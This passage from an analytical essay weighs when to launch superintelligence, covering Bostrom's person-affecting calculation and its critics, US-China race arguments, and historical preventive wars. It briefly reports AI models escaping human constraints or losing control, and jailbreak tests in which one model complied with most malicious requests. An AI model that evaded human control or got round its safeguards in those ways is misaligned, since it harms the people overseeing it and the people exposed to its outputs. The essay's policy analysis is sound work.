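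The conclusion would reverse if a life of about 70 years counted as complete. Old people would then have little to gain, while the young could lose years they would normally have had. Bostrom rejects this idea, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

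But wanting to live longer doesn't settle what risk one person may impose on another. The priority argument is strongest when the badly off risk only their own prospects. Here, a failure would also kill children in the same poor countries, who may have had 60 years ahead of them.

### When future generations count

On an impersonal view, the same reasoning supports far more patience. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay in settling the nearby stars. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a minute part of what extinction would lose. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

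In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view and concluded that people who hold it should emphasise speed, because people now alive must survive long enough to benefit. So the 2026 paper develops a view he had already described, and doesn't contradict his earlier advice to people who count future generations.

Bostrom summarises a model by Binder (2021) in which the goal is humanity's survival. Binder weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The trade-off is much like the one above, but with the yearly chance of human extinction in place of a person's yearly chance of death. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and safety work cuts the remaining launch risk by 10 per cent each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. From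 a start of 50 per cent, this takes about 38 years, compared with nine in the earlier trade-off. Around 60 per cent of the people now alive would die in that time, so it matters a great deal whether the goal is their survival or humanity's.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it, and he asks how long they should use it. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more by comparison. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. In this model, people should stop using AI when that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk.

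How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which puts an upper limit on well-being however rich people get, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the AI brings a 2 per cent chance of extinction each year, the target ratio is five, which people have already passed, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

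Jones says he made up the extinction figures, but his results suggest that a promise of abundance justifies much less risk than a promise of longer life. He finds that large risks can become bearable if AI greatly reduces mortality, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on lifespan, but not a case for speed based mainly on economic growth.

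The number of future people makes no difference in the simple version of Jones's model, because they would share in both the growth and the danger. Stopping AI in that model means giving up the extra wealth forever, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* waiting only postpones the benefit, so future people count overwhelmingly in favour of safety. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's work to study pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the corrected results showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

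Concern for future generations can also favour speed. In his 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, later developed with Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. According to Bostrom's summary, faster growth could shorten this period and make long-run survival more likely, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

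If a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction each year, the total risk is about 39 per cent. If faster growth halved the period but raised the yearly risk to 0.7 per cent, the total would fall to about 30 per cent. If it raised the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the total would stay at about 39 per cent. The argument is more convincing for growth in general than for a race to superintelligence, which might add a large new danger before anyone was rich enough to deal with it.

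### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Many of the replies concerned the 97 per cent figure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper described a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this plan is as good as the original gamble of a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives that long and a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the plan horrifying, but it would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should therefore think the gamble is worse.

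Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable", only to show that, under the model's assumptions, life expectancy rises when the risk is below that level. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same. Both points are fair, but readers had reason to think he was calling the risk acceptable. The table containing the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

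Another objection, from a LessWrong comment by Jan Kulveit, is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He said they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for ageing parents an earlier one, and that he expects the two roughly to cancel out. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he said he might never write.

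That leaves out an important consideration, the wish for humanity to continue. Love for parents may offset love for children, but no opposing wish offsets this one, because hardly anyone wants humanity to end. It is unclear how strong the wish is. The commenter habryka argued that governments plan for nuclear waste and the climate far beyond the lives of current voters. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on people alive now, and that their behaviour fits concern for existing citizens better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

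Even a weak concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the best wait before launch. One LessWrong commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would sacrifice 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any of the cases where it had been, although the extra wait would achieve nothing where safety never improves.

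The change is so large because life expectancy varies little around the best launch date. In the example that starts at 50 per cent, waiting 20 years instead of nine lowers life expectancy by about 11 per cent and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 19 per cent to 6 per cent. The precise dates in Bostrom's tables therefore matter less than they seem to. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can still reject most of the haste just by caring somewhat about what happens after their own death.

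Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that people haven't consented to the risk. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey to support this, though part of his complaint is that nobody has asked the world's population. He wants a solid majority of humanity to consent first, but doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban.

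When Kulveit raised a similar point about the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can inform that choice whoever ought to make it. This is a good reason to do the calculation but a poor defence of acting on it without asking, since a surgeon who has correctly worked out that an operation would help still needs the patient's permission. A single company that launched a superintelligence would be like a surgeon operating on eight billion people, including many who had refused.

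In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deflect the charge that his recommendations are reckless, since he can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state in his paper that the analysis supports no particular policy, and he conceded on LessWrong that people might plausibly quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway. Anyone who quotes it that way would have to defend the person-affecting view, which Bostrom declined to do.

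The calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death, because the worst outcome it includes is zero further years of life. Several commenters noted that a badly aligned AI, or one that obeyed only a few powerful people, might lead to such outcomes for others. If they were bad enough, even a small chance of them could outweigh a large chance of a long life.

Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to escape ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that it had been slow so far. He tested a case in which the death rate fell to its lowest level as soon as a superintelligence was ready, but before its launch, and the recommended pause in the earlier scenario rose from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Even the prospect of one would be a reason to wait longer,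 because people who expect to live much longer have more time to wait. He writes that it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five.

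## The argument for preserving a national lead

Bostrom's calculation considers humanity as a whole, so its result doesn't depend on which country develops advanced AI. Many people in Washington think the country matters a great deal. They argue that the United States is ahead of China in AI, that whoever is ahead when the technology becomes powerful enough will gain a lasting advantage, and that Americans should therefore be wary of anything that lets China catch up, including safety measures that take time.

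Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) gave an influential version of the argument. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative.

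In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace proposals to preserve a national lead to four assumptions: that developers can build AGI soon, that the first country to control it could dominate the others, that it matters greatly which country does so, and that someone else is racing. The window is the time before China catches up, and the fallback is a world where China leads or draws level.

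### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that American models were only several months ahead of Chinese ones, although the gap in computing power was far larger and still growing. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argued that Chinese companies stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and copying American models. If the United States stopped these practices, it argued, the gap between models would grow towards the gap in computing power. Anthropic didn't ask American companies to train models faster.

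Anthropic called 2026 the "breakaway opportunity" because American companies had the best models, the most chips and far more capital, and Anthropic expected these advantages to compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models increasingly help build the next ones. China's advantages would compound in the same way if it got the chips first.

Anthropic's proposals fall under three headings:

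- **Chips.** Governments would spend more on catching smugglers, restrict the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.
- **Copying.** Governments would act against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal, and wants American companies to share what they know about it.
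- **Adoption.** American businesses and agencies would take up AI faster, and the government would promote American AI abroad.

In the paper's favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China can't match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for the technology and repair weaknesses in their software. In the other scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its armed forces and factories, and sells cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic fears that such close competition would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to require them.

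Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict and says they copy its products. Both are reasons to check the premises against other evidence, though neither makes the argument wrong.

### Keeping the lead or spending it

A government with an 18-month lead might refuse any safety rule that could shorten it. It might equally spend six months of it on extra safety work and still finish a year ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly for the second reason, so that the United States could "cash in" some of it if alignment proved difficult. Amodei has since argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*

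Under both plans, a government protects its lead until the time comes to use it, so it is hard to tell which plan it is following. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want to use its advantage for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Supporters of the cautious plan could make it more credible by saying in advance which test results would lead them to stop, and for how long.

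How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose American developers will build a dangerous system in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30. If export controls delay the Chinese system to month 36, the American lead doubles to 12 months, and researchers have up to three years for safety work before China has the system. The United States could get the same 12-month lead by hurrying to finish in 18 months, but researchers would then have only two and a half years. If China responded by finishing in 24 months, the lead would be back to six months, and researchers would have a year less for safety work than under the controls.

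Access to chips can greatly change the size of the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much. If the US government also allowed sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. The government has since loosened its controls more than once. Rendall and colleagues note that it let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they take this as a sign that even Washington isn't consistently racing.

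Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that analysts attributed some of China's recent progress to efficiency, although US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Alexander replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods itself takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's reply is plausible but hard to test while smuggling and copying continue, because nobody can see how well Chinese companies would do without either.

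### How long the lead is

Estimates of the lead vary with what the testers compare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that put Chinese open models four months behind.

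A country can catch up with its rival in one AI skill and remain well behind in another that matters to the rival's military. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But when the British and American institutes tested the model on cyberattacks, they found it significantly below the best recent models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

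Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models scored 6 per cent below American ones in June, compared with 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, put the gap at about 3 per cent by October. These figures don't convert into months. When most models score close to the maximum on a test, even a large difference in ability shows up as a few points. GLM-5.2, one of the models behind the June figure, had reached the top of a coding ranking, yet CAISI (2026) judged that it lagged the American frontier.

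Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies. Most of the estimates in months lie between four and nine, so Anthropic's target would require the lead to grow by at least a third, and perhaps to several times its present length. The estimates mostly compare released models, so they are weak evidence of what either country has in its laboratories.

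For anyone deciding whether to slow down, the size of today's lead may matter less than how the lead would change. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, copied models or espionage. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and halves its speed. If China continues at the old American pace, it catches up in 16 months. If half of its progress comes from American models and slows along with them, it takes 32 months. Measures against copying would therefore lengthen the American lead and also reduce how quickly the United States loses it by slowing down.

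### Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

The argument for accepting serious danger to stay ahead depends on the runner-up losing nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. A country with very advanced AI might overpower one that had only today's models, but not one whose models were a few months behind its own. Dominance might take a lead of many model generations, which rivals can prevent by sabotaging or bombing the data centre or by stealing the leading model. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would reliably stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

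Advocates reply that AI could soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of months becomes an enormous gap in ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but point out that people are also most likely to lose control of the system during such a rapid jump, and a country that lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone.

Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom say what China would lead in. Besides software, drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a slightly better model doesn't provide. He would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

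Anthropic's argument for preserving a lead is fairly good in the case of software. The company says that a government needs only weeks to start using a new ability to find security flaws. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. With a lead of a few months, defenders can repair flaws before an attacker has an equally good model for finding them.

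This argument shows that a lead is worth having, but not that coming second would be a catastrophe. Anthropic itself expects the contest to continue rather than end in a final victory. The less harm a country would suffer from falling behind, the less risk is worth taking to stay ahead.

Some advocates would still rate the fallback very low because they fear permanent dictatorship. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. The fear is reasonable, and it is the strongest reason to care who leads. But Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States, so the value of an American victory depends on who in America would control the system.

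### Whether China is racing

China wants to be a leading AI power. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, and to military purchases of Chinese models. This is evidence of competition, but not of an all-out effort to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies gave away many of their best models.

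Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it accepts having models one or two years behind and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He infers that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, since a two-year lag would otherwise terrify them. If he is right, the United States has more time than it would in a race. It also has less to gain from hurrying, because a follower that copies the leader speeds up when the leader does.

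Official Chinese statements from late 2026 sound more worried about AI than his account suggests. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

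On 16 October China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The proposal weakens one of the signs that Rendall and colleagues rely on, though it falls far short of nuclear secrecy.

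None of this establishes what China is doing in private. A government that fears superintelligence might want an agreement, or might decide that it can't let a rival build superintelligence first. American leaders have also expressed both views, and the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as continuing to race while expressing concern. A huge state-run training project or a ban on leading researchers travelling abroad would be better evidence of what China is doing.

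### What safety rules would cost

Alexander tested the claim that safety rules would lose the race by estimating the cost of the main American proposals of 2025, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He assumed that the testing would cost a company $25 million, at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the full cost to about 1 per cent. He guessed that later rules, such as outside audits and tracking devices on chips, might add another 1 per cent.

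A 2 per cent increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Alexander takes a tenfold advantage to be worth one to two years, so the costs can be expressed as lost time. The table assumes that each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead.

| Change, starting from a tenfold advantage | Advantage left | Lead lost if tenfold is worth one year | Lead lost if tenfold is worth two years |
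|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8-fold | 3 days | 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1-fold | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Ten separate rules each add 10% | 3.9-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the advantage | 2-fold | 8 months | 17 months |

The measured lead in 2026 was shorter than one or two years, so the true losses may be smaller than these. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the dates. Alexander is right that anyone who opposes a 2 per cent cost because of the race should object far more to selling advanced chips. He names David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, as someone who took the opposite position on both.

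The estimate rests on informal conversations and covers a particular set of rules. A law that made companies wait three months before releasing each model could set them back three months no matter how many chips they had, a large part of a four-to-nine-month lead. So Alexander has a good answer to people who say that testing and disclosure will let China win, but not to those who say a long pause will.

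He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and devices that track chips would help catch smugglers. He is more worried about laws such as Colorado's, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Such laws slow the adoption of AI, where China hopes to win.

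### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose an all-out race, that the race could provoke a war, and that the winning system could end up under nobody's control.

Losing the race would be especially galling if the United States had started it. Advocates reply that China may also overtake a country that doesn't race, and that American companies have far more chips. This is a fair answer as long as the export controls on chips remain effective.

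The danger of war grows with the size of the lead. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they would see their own window closing, and states have sometimes gone to war because they expected to weaken. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or try to disrupt American AI projects. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could seem to threaten the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to answer a nuclear attack. Leaders who believed this could be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if they were wrong.

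Anthropic sees a large American lead as a deterrent to aggression and near-equality as unstable. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, accepting that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a computer program. But export controls don't avoid the problem, because a rival that is pulling away looks much the same to Beijing however it does so.

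On the risk of losing control of AI, the two sides agree that close competition encourages carelessness. Anthropic wants to escape that competition by widening the lead, while its critics expect the attempt to make China speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why a race undermines safety research itself. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing meant to warn when a model is too dangerous, and a warning is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

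Advocates answer that a Chinese lead would be even more dangerous. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI tested models using a common trick to get round their safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Whether preserving a lead justifies hurrying depends on what China would otherwise do. Suppose a hurried American launch has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a hurried Chinese launch has a 25 per cent chance. If China is certain to hurry and would beat a careful United States, then American hurrying lowers the risk from 25 to 15 per cent. But if China would have stayed behind anyway, and a careful American launch would have carried a 5 per cent risk, hurrying raises the risk from 5 to 15 per cent.

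Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this dependence as a game between two countries. They start with payoffs that reflect the case for racing, then adjust them for the danger of a race, the doubts about dominance and the benefits of cooperation. Each number is the value of an outcome to one of the countries.

| Outcome | According to the case for racing | After their adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
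| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

With the original numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the adjusted numbers, it does better by holding back unless it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. The paper warns that only the order of the numbers means much, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration. It adds that a country influences how likely its rival is to race, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too.

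This result depends mostly on the value given to cooperation. Before Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, racing alone is also worth 3, so a country never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races. An advocate who thinks that no agreement with China could hold can therefore accept their doubts about dominance and still want to race. The answer changes if a race is so dangerous that letting the rival win alone would be better. If mutual racing were worth −1, for example, a country should hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility, since human extinction may be much worse than Chinese dominance, but they don't base their case on it.

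Some cooperation needs little trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research for the same reason. Sharing it would shrink the lead if the research also made models more useful, but it would reduce the danger no matter who finished first.

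Anthropic supports talks with China on safety but thinks they will go best when the United States is well ahead. However, an agreement to limit development will become harder to check while the United States waits for a larger lead. Such limits would need inspection, and inspectors can find the enormous data centres that advanced AI needs at present. As methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous systems with less equipment.

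## What states have done when they expected to weaken

A country that expects a rival to overtake it can try to stay ahead, make a deal while it is still strong, or fight before it weakens. Historians call the last option a preventive war. Its target may have no plans to attack anyone, whereas a country starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an enemy is about to attack.

### Why a rival's promises aren't enough

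War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. Powell (2006) explains why two countries may fail to reach one even if they agree about how strong each is. The rising country would have to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and nobody could make it keep that promise.

Suppose two countries dispute something that yields 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would keep the remaining 80. One country is in decline, with a 60 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. Fighting now would give it an average of 48 a year. If it waits, its rival could expect 56 a year from a war and won't settle for less, leaving the declining country with 44, so it does better to fight now.

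An even split would leave both countries better off than a war this year, since the declining one would get 50 instead of 48 and the rising one 50 instead of 32. But next year the rising country could get 56 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep to the split. Even if it gave the declining country the whole 100 this year, that wouldn't make up for what the declining country would lose in all the later years.

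If both countries care nearly as much about the future as about the present, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. The left side is what the declining country gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what peace would save. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the right side is 0.2.

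The more destructive the war, the larger the shift in power has to be. If war would destroy 10 per cent of what is at stake, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chances is enough. If it would destroy 40 per cent, the rise has to exceed 67 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

The speed of the shift also affects whether the declining country fights. If the 30-point shift took ten years instead of one, the rising country could offer generous terms for most of that decade. With benefits discounted by about 5 per cent a year, the declining country would still fight over the one-year shift but not the ten-year one.

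In this model, power shifts regardless of what anyone does, as when one economy grows faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments. If a rival can see such an investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, which gives the investing country good reason not to start. Preventive war then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, whose government insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said so whether or not it was true.

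### Windows as a cause of war

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera writes in *Causes of War* that nine major wars since 1756 arguably resulted from real or imagined shifts in power. Leaders who don't want a war may still take a tougher line if they think a war now would be less bad than one later. They may cut negotiations short while their position is strong, or dismiss an agreement because the other side could break it in a few years. The rising country has reason to hide its grievances until it is safe, which makes them harder to settle.

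In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states behave like this. Some of the best evidence comes from what leaders told one another while they were deciding.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Russia was enlarging its army under a programme it expected to finish in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued in July that Germany would "never hit it again so well", because the French and Russian armies were still expanding. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more hesitant. In Van Evera's reading, he thought Germany's advantage was too small to justify choosing a war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one by encouraging Austria to crush Serbia.

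In early 1918 Bethmann Hollweg described the war as preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. This account conveniently put much of the responsibility on the generals. The statements from July 1914 are better evidence because they were made before anyone knew how the war would go.

German leaders also greatly underestimated how destructive the war would be. Van Evera (1984) describes how Europeans came to expect short, decisive wars, even though machine guns and barbed wire had made attacking much harder. Bethmann Hollweg expected "a brief storm". In Powell's terms, d, the destruction caused by fighting, looked small, so a modest shift in power seemed worth fighting over.

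Germany declared war on Russia nine days after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, which left little time to correct such mistakes. Russian generals knew that some Germans wanted to fight before Russia completed its military programme, which gave them a reason to mobilise early. Moltke then argued against further talks because Russia's preparations were putting Germany at a disadvantage.

### Japan in 1941

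Japan's leaders believed in 1941 that their country was at the height of its power and about to lose it. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States had responded in earnest only in 1940. The Japanese navy would therefore be stronger than the American navy in the Pacific for about a year, until a much larger American building programme overtook it. The war in Europe had left the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended. Then, in July 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with two years' supply at most.

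The naval chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told colleagues in September that Japan could still win a war but was growing weaker while the enemy grew stronger. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister the next month, feared that Japan would be "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. He also doubted that a settlement would last, because the United States might use the time to gain strength and then attack. This is the difficulty Powell describes, though Tojo may have been wrong about American intentions.

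The ministers and military chiefs who set Japan's policy gave themselves until 10 October to decide on war. They missed that deadline but went on meeting under great pressure. At the end of October, two cabinet members asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, "even if we have to meet all night". Van Evera finds no sign that the leaders seriously examined in these meetings whether Japan could defeat a country with ten times its industrial capacity.

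That is more direct evidence than the laboratory experiments on scarcity provide that a deadline can lead people to neglect a vital question. It isn't conclusive, since officials may also have avoided the question because they disliked the likely answer.

Japan's plan depended on Germany winning in Europe, which looked much less likely by the spring of 1942. Van Evera thinks that if Japan had waited until then, it might never have attacked. Its leaders had counted the oil and ships they would lose by waiting, but had not considered the value of what they might learn.

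### The United States and its fading nuclear advantage

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this wouldn't last. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this advantage a "wasting asset". According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, but they were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks.

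The atomic bomb was also less decisive than it might seem. In May 1949, a few months before the first Soviet atomic test, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

American defence spending more than tripled, from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Summarising Trachtenberg's research, Van Evera says that officials advised caution while they thought the country was weak and took a much harder line once the build-up was under way. In 1950 and 1951, for example, they didn't plan to start a general war if the Soviet Union attacked Berlin, but from 1952 they did. In 1953 a presidential study group warned that time was working against the United States and recommended a policy that, it admitted, carried "a substantial risk of general war".

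President Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war in a September 1953 memo to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He believed the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the memo to illustrate a different reason for preventive war. A country that can keep the peace may still prefer to fight if staying armed forever would cost more than a war.

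Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), discussing Trachtenberg's work in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, note that he found much more interest in preventive war than most scholars had recognised, and that the evidence changed his mind. Some of the reviewers thought Trachtenberg took the argument too far. Robert Jervis doubted that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them seem, since they often improvise and follow contradictory policies. The memo shows that Eisenhower considered preventive war, but not that he came close to ordering one.

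### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the United States would soon be weaker than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, as the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* records, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about what would follow. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer of these missiles than forecast, and fewer than the United States.

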